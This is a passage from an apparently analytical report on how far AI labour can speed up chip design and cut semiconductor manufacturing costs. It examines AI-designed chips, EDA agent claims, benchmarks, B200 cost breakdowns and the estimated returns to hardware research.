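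The project also had plenty of money and a skilled team, which averaged fewer than 100 people at OpenAI. The engineers kept the design simpler by avoiding difficult new techniques such as stacking processors in three dimensions. Nobody has built the same chip without AI, so there is no way to measure how much each factor contributed. Ho expects AI to speed up future projects but won't promise another nine-month schedule.

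A revised version of the chip was already in the fab in August 2026, with about 25% better performance per watt than the first. Tom's Hardware suggests that such a large gain may mean the first version had oversights, but doesn't say whether AI or people made them.

Speeding up the design phase shortens a whole generation of the feedback loop by a smaller percentage. Jalapeño will take about three years to get from concept to the bulk of its production. If the usual design time would have made this three and a half to four years, OpenAI cut the total by about 15% to 25%, and AI may account for only part of that. The six months between tape-out and the first chips are mostly manufacturing time, which AI models had little chance to shorten.

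Faster design also wouldn't necessarily mean new chips come out more often. Ho doubts that OpenAI will run such fast projects back to back, because the underlying technology won't be ready. It isn't worth replacing a fleet of chips with ones that are only 2% better. Designers who finish early may have to wait for a new manufacturing process or a new generation of memory.

OpenAI's engineers began Jalapeño with models such as o3 and ended with predecessors of GPT-6 Astra, which could work directly in Verilog and were close to operating some design tools on their own. A similar team starting today would have much more capable AI from the first day, so it could probably delegate more than OpenAI's engineers did.

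### Designs from a written specification

Architect Labs, a start-up in Palo Alto, has given AI more of the process on a smaller chip, an AI accelerator for low-power devices called Redwood. Two architects wrote the specification. The company's AI system then modelled the chip's performance, wrote and verified the RTL, and produced the firmware and kernels. The Russian-language article *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* (2026) reports that this took less than two weeks, and that the system could turn a changed specification into a new working version within 48 hours.

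Redwood exists only on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Architect Labs hasn't sent the design to be manufactured as its own chip. The FPGA version produced 12.1 tokens a second when running a small language model, compared with 28 for Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano. The company projects that a manufactured version would reach 49 tokens a second and deliver 3.4 times as much performance per watt as the Nvidia device.

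That projection requires the design to run about four times as fast as it does now. Redwood runs at 250 megahertz on the FPGA, and four times that is close to the Jetson's clock speed. A large speed-up is plausible because purpose-built chips are faster than FPGAs. But the memory would also have to be fast enough, and the projected power use depends on a physical layout that nobody has finished.

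The first RTL version the system loaded onto the FPGA showed no errors. Its tests had exercised at least 95% of both the code and the planned situations in every block. This is impressive for two weeks' work, but mistakes are also much easier to fix on an FPGA, which engineers can reload within days. A mistake in a manufactured chip may require new photomasks and months of waiting.

Architect Labs also ran a language model on Redwood and had it look for improvements to its own operations. The model found several, in kernels and timing. This is a small working example of the loop between AI labour and hardware, though each improvement still has to go through the rest of the design process.

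Kundu's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* describes an experiment that went further into physical design. Verkor, another start-up, gave its system a 219-word specification for a simple processor and received a complete layout 12 hours later. The processor is about as fast as a low-end Intel chip from 2011, and Verkor tested it only in simulation. Elektroniktidningen's *En AI har designat en Riscfemma* lists weaknesses that the developers admit. The AI sometimes treated Verilog, which describes circuits that work at the same time, as a list of instructions to run in order. It also didn't optimise anything unless told to. Engineers would have to do more work before the design could go into production.

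In November 2026, Architect Labs presented Frostbite, a general-purpose processor whose architecture AI agents chose for themselves. The agents read research papers, built models and picked an unusual computing method from 1990 that exposes work a chip can do in parallel. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* reports that Frostbite had 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simpler conventional core across 25 test programs. The ratio was 6.02 on the ten programs the system used for tuning and 3.83 on the other 15.

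Frostbite is better evidence about architecture than an optimised multiplier, because the agents had to choose between different ways of computing. They also didn't merely fit the design to the test, since some of the gain remained on unfamiliar programs. But the results come from simulation, Architect Labs hasn't named the core it used for comparison, and people selected the programs the processor should run well. The agents' first design document contained many physically impossible estimates, and the clock speed fell from 800 megahertz in early synthesis to 500 in the final layout.

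### The design companies' own agents

Most chip companies will probably get AI agents through the EDA software they already use. Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, which dominate that market, all introduced or expanded AI agents in 2026. *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) finds that the largest reported gains are in writing and verifying RTL. An agent can write the code and its tests, run many simulations at once, sort through the failures and try a fix. Engineers used to do much of the sorting and fixing themselves, which often delayed simulations.

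Physical design is harder for the agents. One run of a tool can take days or weeks, according to Rob Knoth of Cadence, so an agent gets few chances to learn from its mistakes. A layout also doesn't simply pass or fail, because there are trade-offs between power, speed and area.

Older software still checks the agents' proposals at every stage, and people still approve the most important steps. The software is deterministic, meaning it gives the same answer each time it runs on the same design. These checks are needed because a language model can write convincing code that is wrong. In September 2025, for example, Synopsys had an assistant that wrote assertions, which are formal statements of what a circuit must always do. Tom's Hardware's *Synopsys adds generative AI for chip development with Synopsys.ai Copilot design software* reports that 80% of its assertions had valid syntax and 70%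 were functionally correct. Newer models should do better, but chip designers need far more certainty than this before they pay for manufacture.

The companies' speed figures look impressive, but they measure different things.

| Reported improvement | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Synopsys, March 2026: 2 times as fast, up to 5 in some cases | specification to verified RTL, against a team's four to six months |
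| Cadence, June 2026: over 40 times as fast | one round of RTL validation that used to take five weeks |
| Synopsys, July 2026: up to 50 times as fast | time to validated RTL, against its own tools without agents |
| Synopsys, July 2026: 25% to 40% | debugging time in early evaluations |
| Fujitsu, September 2026: 10% to 30% | productivity in writing RTL with Synopsys tools |

Synopsys alone reports twofold and fiftyfold gains for producing checked RTL, measured against different baselines. Vendors or their customers supplied all of these figures, and several are upper limits. Even an accurate figure for one task can't be applied to a whole project. If RTL validation took up 30% of the schedule, making it 40 times as fast would make the whole project only 1.4 times as fast.

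Newer products aim to automate more. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI and Synopsys agreed to develop GPT-Synopsys, a model that will operate Synopsys tools directly. Engineers would set objectives and review the finished work, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*. The companies haven't announced a release date. The start-up Cognichip already offers a system that develops several alternative designs from a specification and verifies them. Engineers still select the design they prefer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*.

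### Tests of RTL and verification

Researchers outside these companies have tested language models on smaller tasks, with more mixed results. Code can pass a simulation and still make a poor circuit, so *Synthesis-in-the-Loop Evaluation of LLMs for RTL Generation* (2026) also converts each design into gates and scores the quality of the hardware. The best of the 32 models scored 4.7 times as high as the worst, and simulation alone overstated how ready the designs were by up to 15 points.

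Tasks that resemble an engineer's job are harder for AI. The CVDP benchmark includes debugging and verification problems in which an agent has to edit files and run tools. *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (2026) reports that frontier models still scored relatively low on it. *Benchmarking LLMs for Verilog Design Flows* (2026) finds that, without extra guidance on structure, none of the open models it covers could reliably write complex state machines, which are circuits whose next step depends on what has happened before.

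*RTL-BenchLS* (2026) checks answers more strictly by requiring a formal proof that each one is equivalent to the correct design. It includes 108 real faults and their fixes, which are a better guide to everyday engineering than textbook exercises. Good benchmarks are difficult to make. *From Natural Language to Silicon* (2026), for example, combines 202 tasks from two popular collections, and seven of the reference solutions fail simulation or synthesis with open-source tools.

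These tests are already dated. *From Natural Language to Silicon* used GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, all older than the models OpenAI used in its November 2026 test. OpenAI asked five models to make two small open-source processors faster, with about 112,000 tokens for each attempt. The newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the highest average score on both processors.

All five models scored higher when they designed a processor from scratch than when they improved an existing one. OpenAI attributes part of this gap to the models leaving out features that the test programs didn't need. The scoring also allowed designs to use up to 16 times the original area. A real customer would expect the missing features and have to pay for the extra silicon. The test therefore shows that newer models are better at RTL, but not that they can replace a processor team.

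### Stage by stage

The evidence up to late 2026 suggests the following division of work. "Automated" means AI can do most of a task after people set the goal, and "assisted" means engineers still direct the work and do much of it.

| Stage | Current state | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and specification | human | Jalapeño, Redwood |
| Architecture | human on commercial chips; automated in one simulated design | Jalapeño, Frostbite |
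| Writing RTL | assisted on large chips; automated on small ones | Jalapeño, Redwood |
| Optimising circuits | largely automated | Jalapeño, AMD |
| Verification | assisted; automated up to an FPGA on one small chip | EDA agents, Redwood |
| Physical design | assisted, with floorplanning largely automated at Google | Jalapeño, AlphaChip |
| Sign-off | conventional software, with human approval | Jalapeño |
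| Writing kernels | largely automated for selected operations | Jalapeño |

Counting the rows in which AI does most of the work would not give the research automation share, f, because the stages require very different amounts of labour. Verification can occupy many engineers for months, while a few architects may settle the specification. An assisted stage also mixes tasks that AI can do with tasks that still need people, and no company has published a breakdown.

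Chip design is also only part of hardware research, which includes work on manufacturing processes, lithography machines and memory. Suppose chip design made up 40% of hardware research and AI could do half of it. This would add 20 percentage points to f, enough to reach the explosion model's threshold if its other assumptions hold. If chip design made up only 20%, doing half of it would add 10 points. Jalapeño provides no evidence of how large that share is.

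The project's speed also isn't enough to estimate f, the share of tasks AI can do. In the model, the same number of people do research twice as fast if AI can do 10% of the tasks and AI labour grows a thousandfold, or if AI can do 30% of the tasks and AI labour grows tenfold. Researchers would need to know both how much time AI saved and how much AI labour the engineers used.

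## How far better design and process research reduce manufacturing cost

AI has so far optimised circuits on the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's computing. These dies account for a small part of an AI chip's manufacturing cost. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* gives the most detailed recent breakdown, for a chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Nvidia doesn't publish these costs, so Epoch AI modelled them from analysts' estimates, teardowns and company disclosures.

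| Item | Cost per B200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HBM (192 gigabytes) | $2,900 | 45% |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Parts lost when packaging fails | $1,000 | 16% |
| Two logic dies | $900 | 14% |
| Circuit board, power delivery, assembly and module testing | $500 | 8% |

The last row is the $6,400 minus the other four rows. Testing has no separate row because Epoch AI counts tests of the finished module in the last row and some earlier tests as part of packaging.

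TSMC's CoWoS-L packaging process joins the dies and the memory with tiny silicon bridges. If the package fails its test, nobody can recover the dies or the memory inside it. The estimated loss, $420 to $1,700, is the least certain figure in the table.

Memory's share of component spending is even larger across the industry than for the B200. Epoch AI estimates that for AI chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, it rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while the share of logic dies stayed at 13% to 14%. Part of the difference from the B200 arises because the industry figures count memory lost in packaging as memory. Counted that way, memory's share for the B200 would be about 57%. Newer chips, such as Nvidia's B300 with 288 gigabytes, also carry more memory.

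Estimates for Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, are less reliable. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Pushes Memory Costs Higher* puts the cost of a unit with two Rubin GPUs and one general-purpose processor at $38,902, of which 62% is memory. But the article names no source, and its memory total includes the HBM of only one of the two GPUs. PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148* estimates the price cloud companies pay for a rack, which includes Nvidia's profit.

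Memory for Rubin could become very expensive. The research firm TrendForce cites a Bernstein forecast that HBM4, the type Rubin uses, will reach $53 per gigabyte by 2027. Epoch AI assumed about $15 per gigabyte for the older memory in the B200. At $53, the 288 gigabytes on one Rubin GPU would cost about $15,300, more than twice the cost of making an entire B200.

These are all prices the chip designer pays, so they include the suppliers' profits. TSMC (2026) reported an operating margin of 60.3% for the second quarter of 2026, so its operating costs were about 40% of its revenue.

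### What a design costs per chip

The $6,400 leaves out research and development. The consulting firm IBS, quoted on the website Live in the Future, estimates that designing one chip costs $51 million at 28 nanometres, $298 million at 7, $542 million at 5, and between $500 million and $1.5 billion at 3. The $1.5 billion is for a complex GPU like Nvidia's. The B200's process belongs to the 5-nanometre family, so $542 million is the closest match, and $1.5 billion can serve as a high estimate.

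Epoch AI's model assumes shipments of 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell chips. The table uses the midpoint and compares it with two smaller production runs. One is for Amazon's Trainium2, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates sold about 1.1 million units in 2025. The other is for a hypothetical custom chip.

| Chip | Number sold | Assumed design cost | Design cost per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | 4.75 million | $542 million | $114 |
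| Blackwell, high estimate | 4.75 million | $1.5 billion | $316 |
| Trainium2, 2025 sales only | 1.1 million | $542 million | $500 |
| Invented custom chip | 100,000 | $542 million | $5,420 |

If AI halved the cost of designing a Blackwell chip, the saving would be $57 per chip, or $158 on the high estimate. The B200 reportedly sells for $30,000 to $40,000. If Nvidia passed on the whole saving, buyers would pay 0.2% to 0.5% less for a $35,000 chip. Even if design cost nothing and Nvidia passed that on too, the price would fall by less than 1%.

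A design that makes a chip more productive can be worth far more than one that only lowers its price. If engineers, with or without AI, made the same silicon do 10% more useful work without extra power, each operation would cost 9% less. Chips make up 43% of the yearly cost of a data centre, so Nvidia would have to cut the price of each chip by about $7,400 to achieve the same saving.

Cheaper design matters more for chips that sell in small numbers. For the hypothetical custom chip, halving the design cost would save $2,710 per unit. Savings on that scale could make it worthwhile to design a chip for one company's models or one type of task. Such a chip may do more work per dollar than a general one, so cheaper design could indirectly lower the cost of compute.

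### From a smaller circuit to a cheaper chip

OpenAI's 10% cut in the area of Jalapeño's matrix units gives a realistic size for a circuit improvement. The example below applies the same cut to the B200 and follows it through to the cost of the chip. It rests on these assumptions:

- Matrix units fill 30% of each die. This figure is invented.
- The other circuits move together to close the gaps, so the whole die shrinks by 3%. This is optimistic, because connections around the edge of a die can prevent it from shrinking.
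- A wafer costs $17,000, each die measures 800 square millimetres, and 60% of dies work. These are Epoch AI's central figures.
- The outer 3 millimetres of the wafer are unusable, as in Epoch AI's method.
- Defects land at random, and a single one ruins a die. In practice, designers can often switch off a faulty block and sell the rest.
- 80% of packages pass their test, the midpoint of Epoch AI's range of 65% to 95%.

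A common approximation for the number of dies on a round wafer is:

N = πd²/(4S) − πd/√(2S)

Here d is the usable diameter, 294 millimetres, and S is the area of a die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. If defects occur at random, the yield is Y = e^(−DS), where D is the number of defects per unit area. A yield of 60% on an 800-square-millimetre die implies about 0.064 defects per square centimetre.

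| Step | Original die | Smaller die |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 800 mm² | 776 mm² |
| Dies per wafer | 61.8 | 64.0 |
| Yield | 60.0% | 60.9% |
| Working dies per wafer | 37.1 | 39.0 |
| Cost of one working die | $459 | $436 |
| Two dies, including those lost in packaging | $1,147 | $1,089 |

Making a die 3% smaller yields 5% more working dies per wafer, because less of the wafer's edge is wasted and each die is less likely to have a defect. This saves $58 per chip, which is 0.9% of the production cost and 0.16% of a $35,000 price. If Nvidia passed on the full saving, an hour of compute would be about 0.07% cheaper, which is less than a day of progress at the baseline rate of 37% a year.

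Nvidia could instead keep the die at its original size and fill the space with more matrix units. The existing units would take up 27% of the die instead of 30%, leaving room for 11% more of them. If matrix arithmetic limited the chip's speed for half of its running time and memory limited it for the other half, the chip would finish its work about 5% sooner. Provided the extra units didn't raise the total power draw, each operation would then cost 5% less, which is about 70 times the benefit of a smaller die.

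The gain from extra matrix units would range from nothing, on a workload where the chip always waits for memory, to the full 11% on one where it never does. An AI system that redesigns circuits therefore has to work on whatever limits the chip's performance.

### What higher yields are worth

Process engineers can save more per chip than circuit designers can, because each failed package destroys thousands of dollars' worth of parts. If 95% of packages passed instead of 80%, the loss per good chip would fall from $950 to $200. That $750 saving is 13 times the saving from smaller matrix units. Raising die yield from 60% to 70% would save about another $130.

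Epoch AI reports that Blackwell's packaging yields were low at first and that a change to a mask largely solved the problem by late 2024. Working out which mask to change is mostly thinking, but the engineers also needed failed packages to study and new ones to confirm the fix. With more AI labour, they might have found the cause sooner.

Yield gains are limited because yield can't exceed 100%, and TSMC's older and simpler packaging process, CoWoS-S, already yields 95% to 99%. Faster learning would bring each new process up to that level earlier. This would make every generation slightly cheaper to manufacture, but the savings wouldn't accumulate from one generation to the next, so costs wouldn't fall any faster over time.

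### Computing the masks

Fabs already use AI, and computational lithography is the application with the most published figures. The features on a modern chip are so small that light spreads and blurs them on its way from the mask to the wafer. Engineers compensate by distorting the shapes on the mask so that the blurred image comes out right, a technique called optical proximity correction. Singh's *TSMC and NVIDIA Transform Semiconductor Manufacturing With Accelerated Computing* puts the computation for one chip's set of masks at 30 million hours or more of ordinary processor time.

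TSMC now runs these calculations on GPUs with cuLitho, a software library from Nvidia. Singh, who works for Nvidia, says that 350 GPU systems can replace 40,000 systems with ordinary processors. Most of this gain comes from faster hardware rather than AI. A generative AI model doubles the gain by proposing a nearly correct mask, which conventional physics software then refines. This use of AI is safe because the physics software would correct a bad proposal.

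The benefit in production seems to be much smaller than early tests suggested.

| Reported by | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, TSMC and Synopsys, 2024 | 45 to nearly 60 times faster | shared test workloads |
| Samsung | 20 times | performance of the lithography software |
| Nvidia, June 2026 | 20% to 50% better | cost-effectiveness or turnaround time at TSMC |

Design And Reuse's *TSMC and Synopsys Bring Breakthrough NVIDIA Computational Lithography Platform to Production* reports the 2024 results, and Samsung itself announced the twentyfold gain. The Nvidia (2026) figure compares GPUs with ordinary processors at the same cost of ownership, which may explain much of the gap. A GPU system costs far more than each machine it replaces, so a large gain in speed can mean only a modest gain per dollar.

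The calculations add little to the cost of a chip. Even at $1 for an hour on an ordinary processor, 30 million hours would cost $30 million, or about $6 for each Blackwell chip. Speed matters more than this saving. Singh calls this step a traditional bottleneck in bringing new processes to market, so shortening it could shorten the generation time. Faster computation also makes it practical to use curved mask shapes across a whole chip, which researchers had described for two decades but couldn't compute quickly enough. These shapes could let a fab print finer or more reliable patterns with the scanners it already owns.

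### Watching and steering the fab

Manufacturers also use AI to try to prevent defects or find their causes. In defect inspection, machines photograph wafers between steps, and a vision model finds flaws and sorts them by type so that engineers can trace each type to a particular tool. Nvidia says, without giving a detection rate, that TSMC's models have become better at detecting flaws a few nanometres across and need less relabelling when conditions change.

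Fabs analyse yield by looking for patterns in their own records. TSMC collects hundreds of thousands of process measurements over thousands of steps, far more than engineers could compare by hand. Machine-learning software picks out the ones that matter, and control systems then adjust the settings for the next wafers. TSMC also describes systems that detect faults and keep machines of the same type consistent, since two etching tools with identical settings can produce slightly different results. Nvidia reports a "significant reduction in process variation" but does not report a change in yield or wafer cost.

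TSMC also uses GPUs to schedule the fab, deciding which wafers go to which machine and when. Nvidia reports "notable improvements" in productivity, again without a number. Scheduling could matter because idle equipment is expensive. TechSpot cites an IBS estimate that a 2-nanometre fab producing 50,000 wafers a month costs about $28 billion. Spread evenly over five years at full output, that is about $9,300 per wafer. If better scheduling raised output by a hypothetical 5%, the same fab would cost about $440 less per wafer.

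Researchers looking for new materials can use simulation software to predict how a chemical will behave before anyone makes it. Nvidia reports that its software runs these simulations 50 times faster on average at TSMC. Researchers can therefore screen many more candidates before trying the best ones on wafers. Nvidia (2026) also says that the memory maker SK Hynix plans to apply AI to simulations of its own processes and to a virtual copy of its factories. That work could eventually affect the largest item in a chip's cost, though the announcement contains no results.

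AI can also shorten testing. Test equipment feeds patterns of signals into a chip and checks the responses for faults. Synopsys (2026) says that its AI software reduces the number of patterns and test cycles by up to 20% on chips made by Samsung, while catching the same share of faults. But test times are growing by much more than 20%. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* reports that Blackwell takes three to four times as long to test as Nvidia's previous generation, and that Rubin could take seven times as long. A 20% cut in test time would lower Rubin's multiple from seven to 5.6.

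All of these figures come from companies that sell or use the tools, and several are upper limits. The etching study by Kanarik and colleagues is stronger evidence because all participants had the same task and were scored the same way. But it measured only the cost of research, so it doesn't show how much cheaper the resulting wafers would be.

### The rising price of a wafer

The gains from AI have to offset a strong rise in wafer prices. TSMC doesn't publish its prices, and outside estimates disagree, especially for the 3-nanometre process. Epoch AI uses a median of $20,000 for it, while TechNode's *TSMC sets 2nm wafer price at $30,000* (2025) gives an average of $25,000 to $27,000. The highest figure in the table is for A16, the process after 2-nanometre, and is a rumour from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes*.

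| Process | Estimated price per wafer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 28 nm, in 2014 | about $3,000 | TechSpot |
| 5 nm | $16,000 to $19,000 | Epoch AI |
| 4 nm | $16,000 to $20,000 | Epoch AI |
| 3 nm | $17,000 to $27,000 | Epoch AI, TechNode |
| 2 nm | about $30,000 | TechNode |
| A16 | $45,000 | Tom's Hardware |

Existing processes are becoming more expensive too. TechNews' *傳台積電 2027 年調漲晶圓代工價格！先進、成熟製程最高漲 10%* (2026) reports that TSMC will raise prices by up to 10% in 2027 because materials, equipment and new overseas fabs cost more. By November, TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reported that the rise could reach 20%. A 10% increase would add about $115 to the cost of a B200, twice the saving from smaller matrix units.

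A more expensive wafer can still lower the cost per transistor if it holds enough extra transistors. For many years, each new process achieved this. But data from the Google engineer Milind Shah, which Live in the Future also quotes, show that the cost per transistor has been flat or rising since the 28-nanometre process in about 2012. According to SemiWiki, TSMC's A14 process, due in 2028, will fit close to 20% more transistors onto a chip than the 2-nanometre process, so each transistor will become cheaper only if the wafer price rises by less than that.

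New processes can still lower the cost of compute by making transistors faster or more efficient. A14 should run 10% to 15% faster at the same power, or use 25% to 30% less power at the same speed. Wafer prices also have a limited effect on the total cost. At $30,000 per wafer and the same yield, two dies of the B200's size would cost about $1,600 instead of $900, still far less than the memory beside them costs.

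### Which costs AI labour can reach

AI labour can reduce some of these costs with existing factories. Others will fall only when manufacturers install new equipment, and some reductions depend on building more factories or on robots.

| Cost | AI labour can help now | Needs new equipment | Needs more factories or robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | logic, circuits, layout and checking | little | little |
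| Logic dies | smaller circuits, better masks, yield analysis | new processes | more wafers |
| HBM | chips that need less of it, yield analysis | denser memory | more memory output |
| Packaging | finding the causes of failures | new ways to join dies | more packaging lines |
| Testing | fewer test patterns | faster testers | more test capacity |
| The fab itself | planning and scheduling | newer production tools | construction and maintenance |

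The items in the middle column often begin with thinking work that AI could do, but they save money only after manufacturers have bought the necessary machines. For example, according to ASML (2026), Samsung plans to make future memory chips with High NA EUV, a more precise form of extreme ultraviolet lithography, and would be the first company to do so. AI might help engineers use these machines well, but better software can't give an older machine the same optics.

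Robots would help more with building and maintaining fabs than with production, which is already almost fully automatic.

In the parts of manufacturing that AI labour can affect now, three of the improvements above (a die 3% smaller, a die yield of 70% and a packaging yield of 95%) would together lower the cost of making a B200 by roughly $930, or 15%. If the full saving were passed on, the chip would be 2.7% cheaper and an hour of compute 1.1% cheaper, which equals about two weeks of progress at the baseline rate. This estimate credits AI with all of the improvement, including gains that engineers would have made anyway.

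Memory would then make up more than half of the remaining cost. Designers can't make HBM cheaper, but they can try to use less of it, for instance by moving data more efficiently or storing numbers in fewer bits. Using 10% less HBM would cut the cost of making a B200 by about $360, including the memory lost in failed packages. On a Rubin GPU, the same cut would save about $1,500 at Bernstein's forecast price, not counting such losses. TrendForce reports that Nvidia may also halve the memory attached to the general-purpose processors in its Rubin racks, from about 55 terabytes per rack to 28.

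## Whether past returns to hardware research will hold for AI researchers

Most of the AI improvements examined so far are worth only weeks of progress each, so the optimistic case depends on AI labour finding a long series of them. The explosion model assumes that it would, because its returns to research (r) are about 5, meaning that hardware quality doubles five times whenever cumulative research doubles. That number is drawn from the history of Moore's law, which it may describe badly, and AI systems working on future chips may not get the returns that people got on past ones.

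### Where the figure of 5 comes from

The main evidence is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), who compared progress in several fields with the research that went into them. For chips, they measured progress by the number of transistors on a processor, which has doubled about every two years since 1971. They assumed a constant growth rate of 35% a year, compounded continuously.

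Bloom and colleagues measured research by adding up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers worldwide, then dividing each year's total by the average income of American men with a university degree. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, although some of the money paid for laboratories and materials. The number rose more than 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8% a year.

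These two growth rates are enough to calculate r. In the ideas production function, progress stays steady only if hardware quality (H) grows r times as fast as research effort (L), so:

r = λ/β = growth of H / growth of L = 35% / 6.8% ≈ 5.1

The calculation doesn't need a value for λ, which represents the penalty for working in parallel. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1, which makes β about 0.2. If λ were 0.75, β would be 0.15 and r would still be 5.1.

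Chips are unusual in this respect. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues put β at 3.4, which gives an r of only 0.3. The number of researchers working to keep Moore's law going rose 18-fold over 43 years, while the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-millionfold. Each doubling therefore took only about 15% more researchers than the one before.

*Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, describes dividing one growth rate by another as a naive approach that gives rough estimates. One reason for caution is that the result depends on which research is counted. The table divides the same 35% by different measures of research effort.

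| Research counted | Rise, 1971–2014 | Growth per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the semiconductor share of each firm's research | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| The same, with less weight on conglomerates and some newer firms | 11-fold | 5.6% | 6.3 |
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| All research at chip firms, with less weight on conglomerates and some newer firms | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
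| Intel alone | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

The semiconductor share comes from patents. In 1970, 75% of Intel's patents were for semiconductors, but by 2010 8% were, so the narrow measure leaves out most of Intel's later spending. The Intel row is the least useful because Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so its rise mostly reflects the growth of one firm. A January 2017 draft by Bloom and colleagues gives a better sense of the uncertainty. It put the rise in researchers at more than 75-fold, or about 10% a year, which implies an r of 3.5.

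### The match with recent price-performance

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues use the same relationship in reverse. They divide price-performance growth of 37% a year by an r of 5 and infer that the number of hardware researchers has been growing by 7.4% a year. This is close to the 6.8% that Bloom and colleagues found.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks. An r of 5 is roughly 35% divided by 6.8%, so dividing a similar growth rate by 5 is bound to give a similar answer. The comparison does confirm that price-performance has improved about as fast as transistor counts, which means that switching from one measure to the other hardly changes r. (If 37% is an annual rate, it equals 31% with continuous compounding, and the implied growth in researchers is 6.3%.)

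The data from Bloom and colleagues end in 2014, before the boom in AI chips, so they don't show whether hardware research has kept growing at about 7% a year. If research effort has since grown by 15% a year, for example, r for recent years would be only about 2. But this low figure could be temporary, because new research spending takes years to produce better chips.

### Research and learning that the figures leave out

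The spending figures cover chip and equipment companies but not universities, government laboratories or the makers of wafers and chemicals. These omissions change r only if the missing research grew at a different rate from the companies' spending. If it grew faster, total effort rose by more than 6.8% a year and r is below 5, whereas slower growth would put r above 5.

Gaps in the early records would also mean that r was higher than estimated. Bloom and colleagues included forgotten firms such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor to avoid this problem, but they acknowledge that some early research may be missing. If the true total for 1971 was twice their figure, research rose only about ninefold and r was 6.7.

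Progress that didn't come from the companies' research pushes r the other way. Engineers learn by making chips, which is one reason costs tend to fall as cumulative production rises (the experience curve). Chipmakers also borrow discoveries from other fields, such as materials science. Bloom and colleagues point out that such spillovers would have made research look more productive over time, so they don't undermine the main finding that its productivity fell.

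That reply doesn't justify using r to predict what additional research would achieve. If AI doubled the research at chip companies, it wouldn't automatically double factory experience or discoveries in other fields. If a third of the growth in transistor counts came from these sources, r would fall from 5.1 to 3.4. Optimists can answer that AI would speed up materials science too, and that fabs will keep gaining experience as they make more chips.

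The spending figures also include laboratory equipment, which is why Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put r at about 3 for thinking work alone.

### When transistors stopped getting cheaper

Bloom and colleagues counted transistors, while buyers of compute care about cost. Transistor counts and costs used to improve together, but according to Milind Shah's figures, the cost per transistor stopped falling around 2012.

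A rough check gives a similar result. Nvidia's largest 28-nanometre GPU, from 2015, had 8 billion transistors on 601 square millimetres of silicon. The H100, from 2022, has 80 billion on 814 square millimetres, or 7.4 times as many per square millimetre. But a wafer for the newer process costs $16,000 to $20,000, compared with about $3,000 for the older one. At these prices, each transistor became only 10% to 28% cheaper over seven years, before allowing for inflation or differences in yield. At the baseline rate of 37% a year, price-performance would have improved ninefold over the same period.

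The next processes may not do better. Transistors made on TSMC's A14 process will be cheaper than 2-nanometre ones only if an A14 wafer costs less than about $36,000. The rumoured price for A16, which comes between the two, is already $45,000.

The stall in transistor costs would sharply lower r if r were estimated using transistor counts as a measure of cost. But price-performance has kept improving because engineers have got more computation out of each transistor. The stall therefore doesn't reduce the measured r much, though future gains have to come increasingly from better designs, faster transistors and lower power use.

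### Lower precision and specialised designs

Some of those design gains can't continue for long. Chip designers have already cut numerical precision to as little as 4 bits. Two more halvings would leave only one bit per number, and AI models may not work well with so little precision.

The effect on r depends on what the measure of progress includes. Transistor counts and Epoch AI's newest measure of price-performance both ignore precision, so neither exaggerates r for this reason. An r calculated from raw operations per second would be too high as a guide to the future.

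Specialised designs present a similar problem. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how much of a chip does something other than arithmetic. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it can complete per clock cycle. Even if only a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that third is about ten times as many as a bare 16-bit multiplier needs. The rest control the chip, move data or make the chip more flexible.

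A more specialised chip could recover part of that tenfold overhead, but it would be useful for fewer tasks. Designers have already specialised chips by moving from general-purpose processors to GPUs and then to chips such as Google's TPUs. Once a chip does little except the arithmetic its customers need, further specialisation brings no more gains. An r that includes gains from specialisation will therefore be too high for later decades unless designers find other gains to replace them.

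Peak speed can also understate progress. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* describes Nvidia systems that divide the work of running a model between two sets of GPUs, one for the part that needs the most memory and the other for the part that needs the most computation. Both sets then spend more of their time doing useful work, but their peak speed stays the same. Counting such gains would raise r. These gains also have a limit, because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time.

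### How close conventional chips are to their limits

Energy use provides the clearest physical limit. Ho and colleagues studied CMOS, the type of circuit in nearly all current processors, and found that two things account for most of its energy use: switching transistors and charging the wires between them. The energy for one operation is therefore approximately:

E = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

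Capacitance here is the charge a given length of wire stores at a given voltage. The table compares current values with the ranges that Ho and colleagues consider possible for a chip at the limit.

| Quantity | Today | At the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch (joules) | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ |
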